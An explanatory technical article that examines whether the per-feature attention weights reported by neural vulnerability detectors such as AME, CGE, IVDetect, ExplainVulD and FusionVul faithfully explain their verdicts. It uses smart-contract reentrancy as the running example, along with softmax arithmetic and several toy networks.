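# Feature weights as explanations of deep vulnerability detectors: thresholds, rankings and limits

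## What is a per-feature weight in a vulnerability detector?

A vulnerability detector is a program that reads a piece of code and labels it vulnerable or safe. Some neural-network detectors also output a feature weight, a number between 0 and 1, for each code feature they used. Their developers offer these weights as an explanation of the label.

The clearest example is AME, the detector presented in *Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2021). AME examined `withdraw`, a function from a real contract that handles digital money. It labelled the function as vulnerable to reentrancy, a flaw that lets an attacker withdraw the same money repeatedly, and attached four weights to that label, which sum to 1. A feature that condenses the structure of the whole function received 0.27. The other three weights belong to yes/no questions about the code: whether the function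 checks that the user has enough money (0.23), whether it sends money with a particular command (0.26), and whether it reduces the user's balance only after sending (0.24). Liu and colleagues conclude from these weights that their system can "clearly explain the reasons behind the predictions".

### Smart contracts and the flaws AME looks for

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a transaction ledger that many computers keep jointly. It enforces the terms of an agreement automatically, without an intermediary, once preset conditions hold (*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, 2026). Contracts can hold a great deal of money, and nobody can alter the code at a contract's address after deployment. A developer can plan ahead by putting a small forwarding contract in front and later pointing it at new code, but many do not. Huang, Jiang and colleagues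 (2026) found such an arrangement in only 153 of the 541 real attacks they collected in *CyberChainBench*. This is why people want to check the code before deploying it.

Reentrancy rests on a peculiarity of Ethereum, the blockchain for which developers wrote most of the contracts in AME's data. As Solidity's *Security Considerations*, a page in the documentation of Ethereum's main programming language, explains, any transfer of Ether (the currency of Ethereum) to another contract also hands control to that contract. The recipient can then run code of its own before the sender's function has finished. A simplified function with the flaw looks like this:

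```
function withdraw() {
    uint amount = balance[msg.sender];
    require(amount > 0);                // check the balance
    msg.sender.call.value(amount)();    // send the money
    balance[msg.sender] = 0;            // reduce the balance
}
```

The attack runs as follows in the example that Liu, Qian and colleagues gave in *Combining Graph Neural Networks with Expert Knowledge for Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2021), a companion paper to the one on AME:

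1. The attacker's contract deposits 10 Ether and calls `withdraw`.
2. The function finds a balance of 10 and sends 10 Ether.
3. The arriving money sets off the attacker's fallback function, a piece of code that a contract runs automatically when it receives a payment. This code calls `withdraw` again.
4. The first call has not yet reached its last line, so the recorded balance is still 10 and the function pays out another 10.

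The attacker ends up with 100 Ether for a deposit of 10. If the function set the balance to 0 before sending anything, the second call would pay out nothing. In June 2016 attackers used this flaw to take 3.6 million Ether, then worth about 60 million dollars, from a contract known as The DAO.

AME also checks for two other flaws. A contract has timestamp dependence when a critical step, such as picking the winner of a game, depends on the time recorded in a block of the ledger. The miner who produces the block can shift that time within a short interval. An infinite loop never exits. Because the user pays a fee for every step of execution, the function uses up the fee and aborts without changing anything.

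These flaws were common research targets around 2021, but they are a small part of what goes wrong in practice. Reentrancy is the root cause of 9% of the attacks that Huang and colleagues collected, compared with 32% for accounting errors and 23% for price manipulation. Their list of root causes has no separate entry for the other two flaws.

### What a detector takes in and puts out

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three main ways to find vulnerabilities automatically. Static analysers apply rules written by people, learned detectors infer patterns from labelled code, and large language models take code as input and output a verdict. AME is a learned detector that also draws on human-written rules. It takes the source code of one function and outputs a label for one type of flaw (1 for vulnerable, 0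 for safe) and a weight for each feature.

Three of its four features are expert patterns, which are hand-made yes/no facts about the code. For reentrancy, Liu and colleagues call them `enoughBalance`, `callValueInvocation` and `balanceDeduction`. The second is found by searching for the keyword `call.value`, while the other two take some analysis of the code's syntax and meaning. All three are "yes" for the simplified function above, where a reader can match them, in order, to the balance check, the transfer, and the reduction of the balance after the transfer.

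Expert patterns are easy to read but error-prone. Of the 307,396 Ethereum functions in the AME data, 5,013 contain a call to `call.value`, which makes reentrancy possible but not certain. A fixed pattern can also miss an attack that its author did not foresee or one disguised to evade it.

The fourth feature is meant to make up for this. AME turns the function into a graph whose nodes represent important calls and variables and whose edges represent execution order and data flow. A graph neural network, which passes information between nodes along the edges, then condenses the graph into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the graph feature. Training determines what the numbers encode, and none of them has a name such as "balance reduced too late".

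The four weights therefore belong to different kinds of features. The 0.26 is for `callValueInvocation`, a fact that anyone can check in the source code. The 0.27 is for the graph feature, which is whatever the network extracted from the whole function. That may well include the same fact, since the graph for reentrancy has nodes for the `call.value` command and for the variable that stores the user's balance.

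With these features, AME reached an accuracy of 90.19% on reentrancy, 86.52% on timestamp dependence and 80.32% on infinite loops. Slither, the best rule-based tool in the comparison, reached 77.12% on reentrancy. These figures date from 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest. Language models are now widely used to detect vulnerabilities, and *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on them discover and confirm vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention, and that their reports are valid as often as an expert's. Older test sets also made detectors look better than they were. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) cites a model that had an F1 score of 68.26% on one such set and 3.09% on a stricter one, where F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are right.

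Learned detectors are still being developed, though. In VulnLens, a system by Trad and colleagues, a language model describes a function from seven fixed angles. A separately trained network then uses attention to combine the descriptions with the code and decides whether the function is vulnerable. On a test set of 526 functions, VulnLens was right 75.5% of the time, 4.2 percentage points more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model that judged the code directly. Although AME's accuracy figures are out of date, detectors still combine several features through learned weights, and it is still tempting to read those weights as explanations.

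### Softmax and attention

AME's weights sum to 1 because they come from a function called softmax. Softmax takes a list of scores, which can be any real numbers, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose four features have the scores 2, 1, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 13.83, so the weights are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. Adding 10 to every score would not change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Every weight is positive, even for a feature with a negative score, and one weight can rise only if at least one other falls.

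The best-known use of softmax weights inside a network is attention, which began in machine translation. The network in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) turns the source sentence into a series of vectors. For each word of the translation, it computes a weighted sum of these vectors, with large weights for the parts of the sentence that it uses to produce that word.

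Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, put the operation into the form now in general use. Each item has two vectors, a key and a value. The network compares a third vector, the query, with every key by taking their dot product (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results). It scales these scores down and passes them through softmax. Each weight then multiplies its value, and the network adds the products together. With the weights from the example above, the output would be

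$$0.53\,v_1 + 0.20\,v_2 + 0.20\,v_3 + 0.07\,v_4$$

and the next stage of the network receives this mixture in place of the four separate vectors. Here a weight has a job to do. If someone reached into the network and changed 0.53 to 0.10, the mixture would generally change, and the prediction might change with it. It is natural to hope that such weights also show people what the network used, and Vaswani and colleagues themselves mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit.

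Liu and colleagues call AME's four numbers attention weights too, although these weights do not multiply the features in a sum of this kind.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The weights for `withdraw` explain a single prediction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls this a local feature attribution, meaning a set of importance scores for the features of one input. Liu and colleagues also collect the weights over all the functions in the test set, count how often each feature scores highly, compute averages, and offer the result as a "grand picture" of which features matter.

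These two kinds of explanation serve different readers. A developer repairing `withdraw` needs the explanation for that function, while a researcher deciding which expert pattern deserves more work needs the summary. The summary would mislead the developer if a feature decided the label in a handful of functions but hardly mattered on average.

For either use, an explanation can be good in two easily confused senses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. In the simplified `withdraw` function, an expert would point to the order of the last two lines, so an explanation that singled out `balanceDeduction` would be plausible. It would be faithful only if the detector's label depended on that pattern. The detector could instead have reacted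 to the mere presence of `call.value`. The label would still be right, but on much weaker grounds, and users would find out when the detector flagged a safe function containing the same command.

A plausible explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users because sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but they have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. By the same reasoning, a security expert's approval of AME's weights shows only that they are plausible.

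There is some evidence that a network can classify code as vulnerable for different reasons than an expert would. Al Atiiq and colleagues traced the internal computations of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, on 472 samples of C and C++ code. They report that the model relied mainly on components that respond to safe coding patterns, and classified code as vulnerable when these components stayed inactive. If the analysis is right, a faithful explanation of the model's verdicts would have to mention the missing safe patterns, whereas an expert would normally name the flaw. AME is a different and much simpler kind of network, so the finding does not carry over to it directly. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that a detector that agrees with an expert does so for the same reasons.

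Researchers have several tests for faithfulness but no single agreed measure. Shanklin and colleagues show that two accepted tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The tests all concern what the model actually does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines faithfulness in these terms, as opposed to what a human would do with the same input. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simple enough to read leaves something out.

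Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other, and they cite attention as a case where such a claim was called into question. AME therefore doesn't gain an advantage just because its weights come from the detector itself rather than from a separate tool applied afterwards. Liu and colleagues base their reading of these weights as importance on an expectation: "we believe that the attention weights could highlight the feature importance."

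Feature weights have been proposed as a way to help users find bugs, by warning them about expert patterns with high weights. A user who follows such a warning will look first at the lines behind the highest-scoring pattern and assume that the detector's verdict came from there. It therefore matters whether the weights show what produced the verdict or are only numbers reported next to the label.

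## How does the network compute a weight for each feature?

AME first computes the answers to the three yes/no questions and builds the graph. It turns these four features into vectors, multiplies each vector by a learned coefficient, and merges the results into one final vector, *v*, which determines the label. It then computes each feature's reported weight by comparing the feature with *v*, and no later step in the network uses these weights.

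### Extracting the expert patterns

Liu and colleagues define three expert patterns for each flaw. They drew on earlier detection tools for most of the patterns and added `enoughBalance` and `timestampContamination` themselves.

| Flaw | Pattern | Question about the function | How the tool answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | `callValueInvocation` | Does it contain a `call.value` command? | keyword matching |
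| Reentrancy | `balanceDeduction` | Does it reduce the user's balance after sending the money? | syntax analysis |
| Reentrancy | `enoughBalance` | Does it check the user's balance before sending? | syntax analysis |
| Timestamp dependence | `timestampInvocation` | Does it read `block.timestamp`? | keyword matching |
| Timestamp dependence | `timestampAssign` | Does it store the time in a variable or pass it to another function? | syntax analysis |
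| Timestamp dependence | `timestampContamination` | Can the time affect the condition for a critical step? | taint analysis |
| Infinite loop | `loopStatement` | Does it contain a `for` or `while` loop? | keyword matching |
| Infinite loop | `loopCondition` | Can the loop reach its exit condition? | syntax analysis |
| Infinite loop | `selfInvocation` | Does it call itself outside any `if` statement? | syntax analysis |

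Keyword matching only searches the text, while syntax analysis breaks the code into statements and works out what each one does and their order. `balanceDeduction` needs syntax analysis because its value depends on whether the balance changes before or after the transfer.

Taint analysis follows a value through the program. For example, a lottery function might copy `block.timestamp` into a variable `t`, compute `seed` from `t`, and pay out if `seed` equals 7. The analysis marks `t`, then marks `seed` because its value depends on `t`. It then finds a marked variable in the payment condition, so the answer to `timestampContamination` is "yes". For a function that only records the time of a deposit, the answer would be "no", even though both functions contain `block.timestamp`.

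The patterns for one flaw also overlap. A function can have `timestampContamination` only if it also has `timestampInvocation`, and `balanceDeduction` only if the deduction comes after a `call.value` command. AME later divides a total weight of 1 among these overlapping patterns.

### Turning the patterns and the graph into vectors

AME represents each pattern by a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the pattern. It appends one more digit, which is 1 if the function has the pattern and 0 if it doesn't. With three patterns, `enoughBalance` could be (1, 0, 0, 1) for a function that checks the balance and (1, 0, 0, 0) for one that doesn't. A small feed-forward network turns this list into the vector that the rest of AME uses.

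Only the last digit differs from function to function, so once training is over, the small network can output just two vectors for each pattern, one for "yes" and one for "no". The three patterns together allow at most eight combinations. If two functions have the same three answers, AME can tell them apart only by the graph feature. An absent pattern also enters the network as a vector and gets a weight like any other feature.

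The companion paper's detector, CGE, joins the three lists into one and passes them through a single network, so it has one vector for all the expert patterns and one for the graph. `callValueInvocation` would then have no vector of its own to weight. AME can report a weight for each pattern because it keeps the patterns separate for longer.

In the companion paper's example, the graph of a small `withdraw` function has three core nodes for the elements most relevant to reentrancy: the function itself, the variable that holds the user's balance, and the `call.value` command. A less important variable, `amount`, becomes a normal node. Another node represents the fallback function of an imagined attacker. One edge runs from `call.value` to this node and another from there back to `withdraw`, so the graph contains the route of the attack even though the attacker's code is not part of the contract.

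The tool then simplifies the example's graph to three nodes. It removes the normal node and the attacker's node but adds their information to the nearest core nodes. The information about `amount` goes to both the balance and the `call.value` command.

Every edge has a type, such as "assigns a value" or "comes next", and a number for its place in the order of execution. The graph neural network processes the edges in this order. At each edge, it computes a message from the edge's type and the current state of the start node, then uses the message to update the state of the end node. Two functions with the same commands in a different order can therefore produce different states, so the graph feature can show that a function reduces a balance too late.

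To get from the nodes to a single vector, CGE joins each node's final state to its initial state and computes two vectors from the pair, $g_i$ and $o_i$. It multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products over all nodes:

$$G = \text{FC}\Big(\sum_i o_i \odot g_i\Big)$$

Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and FC is a fully connected layer, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The entries of $o_i$ come from a softmax and scale each node's contribution to the graph feature $G$. These entries are also weights, and changing them would generally change the prediction, but CGE does not present them to the user as an explanation.

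### From the features to the label

AME now has four vectors, $x_1$ to $x_4$, one for the graph and three for the patterns. It computes a self-attention coefficient $a_i$ for each of them and multiplies the vector by it. Encoders, which are further small networks, process the scaled vectors, and AME concatenates the results (places them end to end) to arrive at *v*. In simplified notation:

$$\tilde{x}_i = a_i\,x_i, \qquad v = f\big(\tilde{x}_1, \tilde{x}_2, \tilde{x}_3, \tilde{x}_4\big), \qquad \hat{y} = \text{round}(\text{sigmoid}(v))$$

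The function $f$ stands for the encoders and the concatenation, and $\hat{y}$ is the label. The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and rounding that value gives 0 (safe) or 1 (vulnerable).

The last formula applies the sigmoid to a vector, which gives another vector, but the label is a single number. Liu and colleagues do not state how AME gets from one to the other. It probably does something similar to CGE, which uses three fully connected layers to reduce the merged features to one score before the sigmoid. Readers can look for the missing step in AME's code, which is public on the GitHub profile Messi-Q. Whatever that step is, the label depends on the function's code only through *v*.

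The coefficients $a_i$ are gates, learned numbers that multiply features before the network makes its prediction. Setting the gate of `balanceDeduction` to 0 would turn that pattern's vector into all zeros, which would generally change *v* and might change the label. AME reports different numbers, although the gates would be the natural ones to show a user who wants to know what went into the prediction.

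The effect of a gate depends on the layers that follow it, so even a gate's size is not a direct measure of importance. Suppose the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Making the gate ten times larger and every number in that matrix ten times smaller would leave every prediction unchanged.

### From the final vector to the reported weights

The weights come from a separate calculation. AME takes the inner product (another name for the dot product) of *v* and each feature's vector, here called $h_i$, and passes the four results through softmax:

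$$w_i = \frac{e^{\langle h_i,\,v\rangle}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{\langle h_j,\,v\rangle}}$$

An inner product is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions. A high weight therefore means that the feature's vector is closer in direction to *v* than the other features' vectors are, or that it is longer. AME computes the weights from the finished *v*. The label $\hat{y}$ also depends on *v*, but not on the weights $w_i$.

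The feature weights are read-out weights, meaning that AME computes them alongside its prediction but does not use them to make it. AME would still label `withdraw` as vulnerable if the four weights it reported for that function were replaced with any other numbers.

The inner products can be partly recovered from the weights, because the difference between two inner products is the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. For the largest and smallest weights of `withdraw`, the difference is ln(0.27/0.23), or about 0.16. If the inner products had been equal, all four weights would have been 0.25, which is also the threshold above which Liu and colleagues call a weight high.

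A toy network with two features shows the difference between a gate and a read-out weight. The features are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their gates are 0.8 and 0.5, and the sum of the gated vectors is *v* = (0.8, 0.5). A final layer multiplies the first entry of *v* by 3 and the second by −2, which gives a score of 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4. The sigmoid of 1.4 is 0.80, so the label is "vulnerable". The inner products of the two features with *v* are 0.8 and 0.5, and softmax turns them into read-out weights of 0.57 and 0.43.

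If we lower the first gate from 0.8 to 0.2, *v* becomes (0.2, 0.5) and the score falls to −0.4. The sigmoid is then 0.40, and the label flips to "safe". The read-out weights also change, to 0.43 and 0.57, because they are computed from *v*, but they do not affect the score.

The comparison with a speedometer overstates the value of the weights, however, because a speedometer measures the right quantity. If we restore the original gates and reverse the signs in the final layer, to −3 and 2, the score becomes −1.4 and the label becomes "safe". But *v* is the same as before, so the weights are still 0.57 and 0.43, and the toy network gives the same explanation for opposite verdicts. This happens because the formula for the weights leaves out the final layer, which determines which directions in *v* count towards "vulnerable" and which count against it. Even in the original version, the second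 feature lowered the score by 1.0 but still received a weight of 0.43 for a verdict of "vulnerable".

If AME has a final layer of this kind, the same holds for its weights. The missing step between *v* and the label therefore matters, because it contains the part of the network that uses a description of the function to classify it.

Read-out weights could still be a fair guide to which features mattered, because *v* is built from the features and will often resemble one that shaped it strongly. But the formula doesn't guarantee this, and features that carry the same information are a problem. Suppose that both features in the toy network are (1, 0) and that the second has a gate of 0, so it contributes nothing. Then *v* is (0.8, 0), both features have the same inner product with it, and each gets a weight of 0.5. Using the gated vectors in the inner products would help only a little, as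 the second feature would still get 0.35. AME may have this problem, because its graph feature overlaps with its expert patterns.

Training does not necessarily correct such errors. It adjusts the network's parameters to reduce mistakes. If only mistakes in the label count, training adjusts a gate that suppresses useful information, because the gate makes the predicted label less accurate. A misleading read-out weight does not affect the predicted label, so it can remain uncorrected.

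### Data and accuracy

AME's data come from two blockchains. For reentrancy and timestamp dependence, Liu and colleagues used the 307,396 Ethereum functions from 40,932 contracts. For infinite loops, they used 13,761 functions from 4,170 contracts on VNT Chain, an experimental blockchain whose contracts are written in a version of C. They trained on a random 80% of the functions and tested on the other 20%.

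The task was smaller than the total number of functions suggests. Only 4,833 of the Ethereum functions contain `block.timestamp`, and about as many contain `call.value`. Liu and colleagues calculated CGE's reentrancy results only from functions with `call.value`, since the others are safe from this attack and a keyword search can rule them out. They set aside a fifth of these functions, about 1,000, for testing.

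The test of AME probably had the same restriction, as both papers give the same accuracy for the rule-based tool Slither. If so, the answer to `callValueInvocation` was "yes" for every function in the reentrancy test. A feature that never varies within a test cannot by itself help to separate vulnerable functions from safe ones there, although it may still affect how the network uses the other features. Its read-out weight can still differ between functions, because *v* does. With that answer fixed, the three patterns would have at most four combinations of answers, so any finer distinction would have to come from the graph feature.

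CGE, which has no separate weights for the patterns, reached an accuracy of 89.15% on reentrancy, 89.02% on timestamp dependence and 83.21% on infinite loops. AME was about one percentage point more accurate on reentrancy and two to three points less accurate on the other two flaws. These differences come from how the two networks process and combine the features. They cannot come from the read-out weights, because deleting the formula for $w_i$ would not change any label. For the same reason, AME's accuracy is no evidence that its weights are right.

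### Where other detectors put their weights

Other detectors do use their weights to make the prediction, but they differ in what they assign weights to and whether they show the weights to the user.

IVDetect, a vulnerability detector for C and C++ code, uses learned weights as gates on its features but explains its verdicts by other means. *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) describes how it represents each statement by several kinds of features, including its words, its syntax, its variables and their types, and the statements it depends on. An attention layer learns a weight $W_i$ for each feature $F_i$, and the network multiplies the two to get $F'_i = W_i \cdot F_i$. A graph neural network then produces the verdict from the scaled features, so changing $W_i$ would generally change the prediction.

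IVDetect uses a separate tool, GNNExplainer, to explain its predictions. The tool searches for a small part of the program's graph that gives nearly the same prediction as the whole function. It learns a mask that hides some edges and keeps others, and the statements that remain are the explanation. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a Linux kernel function that copies data from a user's program twice and can go wrong if the data change in between. The explanation consists of eight lines of the function, including the two they identify as vulnerable.

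The mask points to lines that a developer can inspect, whereas the gates' feature weights could at best show that variable names mattered more than syntax in some statement. The mask also comes from running the detector on altered inputs, so it has at least some connection with what the prediction depends on.

ExplainVulD does report its gates, though not on their own. Haque, Ali and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks*. It turns a function into a graph whose nodes are small pieces of code, such as a variable or a condition. After two rounds of exchanging information along the edges, each node has a vector $h_i$. A softmax gives each node a weight $\beta_i$, and the network adds up the weighted vectors and classifies the sum:

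$$z = \sum_i \beta_i\,h_i$$

The weights $\beta_i$ are gates in the full sense, because the classifier receives only $z$. To explain a prediction, ExplainVulD averages each node's weight with a second number, the length of the gradient, which measures how strongly the output would react to a small change in the node's input:

$$r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{gradient length}_i + \beta_i\big)$$

By the time the network applies the gate $\beta_i$, the vector $h_i$ already contains information from neighbouring nodes, so a high weight on a node may be due to the code around it. The second number uses the gradient with respect to the node's own input, so it measures the effect of that input, which the gate does not.

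But the two numbers have different scales. The attention weights $\beta_i$ sum to 1 over all nodes, so they average 0.005 in a graph of 200 nodes, while a gradient can have any length. If the gradients have lengths around 0.1, they will largely determine the ranking. Half of an edge's score comes from the length of a learned vector that depends only on the edge's type, so this half is the same for every "assigns a value" edge in every function.

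FusionVul places its weights at the very end, where their effect is easiest to calculate. In *FusionVul* (2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues combine three branches. One reads the code as text, one reads it as a graph, and one uses a fusion of the two. Each branch makes its own prediction, and the detector takes a weighted average:

$$p = \mu_1\,p_{\text{text}} + \mu_2\,p_{\text{graph}} + (1 - \mu_1 - \mu_2)\,p_{\text{fused}}$$

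Here one can calculate exactly how much each branch adds to the result. Suppose the three branches put the probability of a vulnerability at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the result is 0.36 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.54, and the function counts as vulnerable. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the same probabilities give 0.39, and the function counts as safe.

Yang and colleagues found both sets of weights by experiment. The first gave the best balance of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of flaws found) on the Devign dataset, and the second gave the highest F1 score on the SVulD dataset. They call the method "sample-aware", but the weights are preset, not adapted to each function, so they cannot explain why FusionVul flagged one function and not another. By contrast, *SAEL* (2025), a detector for smart contracts, uses a gating network to compute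 the weights of its three expert models from each input.

The results on SVulD also show that even a working weight can be a misleading measure of importance. The graph branch got a weight of 0.5 and the text branch only 0.1, yet a version of FusionVul that used only the graph had an F1 score of 29.33%, compared with 51.00% for a version that used only the text. One possible reason is that a branch's influence depends on both its weight and the probabilities it produces. A branch whose probabilities all lie near 0.5 needs a large weight to change the average much, while a branch that produces probabilities such as 0.02 or 0.98 can do so with a small one. Setting the graph branch's weight to zero did lower the F1 score from 53.9% to below 41%, so the combined detector relied on the graph branch even though it performed poorly alone.

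## What does a weight say about one function?

For `withdraw`, AME reported weights of 0.27 for the graph feature, 0.26 for `callValueInvocation`, 0.24 for `balanceDeduction` and 0.23 for `enoughBalance`. Liu and colleagues present these weights as a clear explanation of the verdict. The weights do not support the conclusion that the structure of the function mattered most, closely followed by the `call.value` command, though a developer who read them as an explanation would draw it.

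### Four nearly equal weights

If AME had weighted the four features equally, each weight would be 0.25. None of the published weights is more than 0.02 away from that. Entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread, puts a number on this:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \ln w_i$$

For `withdraw`, *H* is 1.3843, about 99.9% of the maximum for four features (ln 4, or 1.3863), so the four weights are nearly equal. The percentage has to be this close to 100% to support that conclusion, because entropy falls slowly at first as weights become unequal. Weights of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 still reach 96% of the maximum, although one is twice as large as each of the others.

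The scores behind the weights are also close together. The largest gap is ln(0.27/0.23), or about 0.16. Liu and colleagues give only two decimals, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.20. The gap between the top two features is about 0.04. If all four scores were equal and one rose by 0.1, its weight would go from 0.25 to 0.27.

Small differences can still be informative if they are stable. If `enoughBalance` received 0.23 in nearly every vulnerable function and 0.25 in nearly every safe one, 0.23 would be a useful signal. The four weights for one function aren't enough to check for such a pattern. A reader would also need the weights of comparable functions, ideally including a repaired version of `withdraw` that reduces the balance before sending the money.

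Nearly equal weights also don't show that the features were equally important. In the earlier toy network with two identical features, each got a weight of 0.5 even though one contributed nothing.

### No sign, and no "yes" or "no"

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines an attribution in the usual sense, as a feature's signed contribution to the prediction, measured against a reference input. A positive attribution means the feature raised the score, and a negative one means it lowered it. AME's weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

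The weight also does not reveal whether the function has the pattern, since AME assigns weights to absent patterns too. The 0.23 for `enoughBalance` therefore has four possible readings, and each of them is plausible:

| | Evidence for "vulnerable" | Evidence for "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| **The function checks the balance** | Such checks are common in functions that pay out money, which are the risky ones. | The check is a safeguard. |
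| **The function does not check the balance** | A safeguard is missing. | The function may not handle users' balances at all. |

Even experts could disagree about the top row. The simplified `withdraw` function has the check, but the check does not stop the attack because the balance it reads is out of date when the attacker calls again.

The row is easy to determine, because AME first computes the answer to each yes/no question and could print it beside the weight. Determining the column is harder, because it depends on what the later layers do with the feature.

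Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the mathematics of this problem for a small text classifier that uses attention. In the simplest version of their model, with a single set of attention weights, the score of a text is

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,c_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of word *t* and $c_t$ is the number that the final layer computes from that word's vector. A text with a score above zero counts as positive. Suppose two words have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and $c_t$ is −1 for the first and 2 for the second. They contribute −0.6 and 0.8, so the score is 0.2 and the text counts as positive. The word with the larger weight counted against the verdict. If $c_t$ were 0 for some word, its attention weight would make no difference at all.

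Lopardo and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence in which the word "questionable" lowers the score. Attention gave the word a high weight but, unlike two of the other methods they tried, could not show that its effect was negative. It also ranked "popular" as the most important word in the sentence, which none of the other methods did.

Their attention weights are at least multiplied by something in calculating the score, so a user who knew every $c_t$ could calculate the contributions. AME's weights are not used to calculate the label, so multiplying them by the output of a later layer would not give contributions.

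### Weights that must sum to 1

Softmax divides a fixed total among the features, so a feature's weight depends on the scores of all the others. Here are two invented functions:

| Feature | Score in function A | Weight in A | Score in function B | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph feature | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.61 |
| `callValueInvocation` | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.22 |
| `balanceDeduction` | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.08 |
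| `enoughBalance` | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.08 |

The score of `callValueInvocation` doubles from function A to function B, yet its weight falls because the graph feature's score rises even more. The weights of the two balance patterns drop by two thirds even though their scores stay the same. A reader who compared only the weights would think that all three patterns had become less relevant in function B.

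Ratios avoid this problem, because the ratio of two weights depends only on the scores of those two features. The ratio between the two balance patterns is 1 in both functions, while the ratio of `callValueInvocation` to either of them rises from 1 to *e*, about 2.7. For `withdraw`, the ratio of `callValueInvocation` to `balanceDeduction` is 0.26/0.24, or about 1.08.

The fixed total also hides how close the verdict was. In most of the methods that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* covers, the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the reference. That total is smaller for a function that barely crosses the threshold for "vulnerable" than for one to which the detector gives a 0.99 probability of being vulnerable. AME's weights add up to exactly 1 in both cases, and also when the detector labels a function as safe.

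The weights also depend on how the developers divide the code's properties into features. If two features have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5. If the developers then add an exact copy of one of them, each of the three gets a third, and the duplicated property now has two thirds of the total. AME has two features for the user's balance and one for the transfer command, so with equal scores the balance would get twice as much weight as the transfer.

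### Overlap between the graph and the patterns

The graph feature repeats much of what the patterns record. In the companion paper, Liu and colleagues list the parts of a function that become core nodes, the nodes that remain after the tool simplifies the graph. Most of them match an expert pattern:

| Flaw | Core nodes | Patterns about the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | `call.value` and other transfer commands | `callValueInvocation` |
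| Reentrancy | the user's balance and variables that directly affect it | `enoughBalance`, `balanceDeduction` |
| Timestamp dependence | reads of `block.timestamp` | `timestampInvocation` |
| Timestamp dependence | variables that receive the time | `timestampAssign` |
| Timestamp dependence | calls that use the time as a seed for random numbers | `timestampContamination`, in part |
| Infinite loop | `for` and `while` loops | `loopStatement` |
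| Infinite loop | variables in the loop's exit condition | `loopCondition` |
| Infinite loop | calls to the function itself | `selfInvocation` |

A `require` or `if` statement has its own type of edge, so the graph can record a balance check. The order of the edges shows whether the balance changes before or after the transfer. In principle, a network could compute the answers to all three reentrancy questions from the graph alone.

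When two features encode the same fact, the data doesn't determine how a network should split that fact's contribution between them. Suppose a detector adds *a* to its score if the pattern indicates a `call.value` command, and *b* if the graph contains one. The two conditions always hold together, so only the sum *a* + *b* affects the predictions. A detector with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 gives every function the same score as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, but the first attributes the contribution of 2 entirely to the pattern and the second entirely to the graph.

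The weights of `withdraw` therefore cannot show whether AME reacted more to the transfer or to the balance. The two balance patterns have a combined weight of 0.47, compared with 0.26 for the transfer. The transfer leads by 0.53 to 0.47 if the graph feature's 0.27 is about the `call.value` node, but the balance leads by 0.74 to 0.26 if it is about the balance node. Both readings make the generous assumption that the weights are shares of credit.

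The graph feature can also contain something that no pattern covers. Liu and colleagues describe a real contract with two functions. `withdrawAll` correctly reduces a user's recorded rewards before paying them out. `getBonusWithdraw` adds a bonus of 0.1 Ether for new users, then calls `withdrawAll`, and only afterwards records that the user has had the bonus. An attacker's fallback function can therefore call `getBonusWithdraw` repeatedly and collect a new bonus each time. CGE found the flaw, but four of the five rule-based tools that Liu and colleagues tried missed it, and the fifth, Securify, issued warnings in the wrong places.

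In this contract, `balanceDeduction` would be "no" for `withdrawAll`, because the deduction comes before the transfer. The mistake involves a different variable, which records who has received the bonus. If AME flagged the contract and gave the graph feature a high weight, the weight might well be right, but it would not lead the developer to that variable. A high weight looks the same whether the graph captured a hidden dependency or only duplicated the information that the code contains `call.value`.

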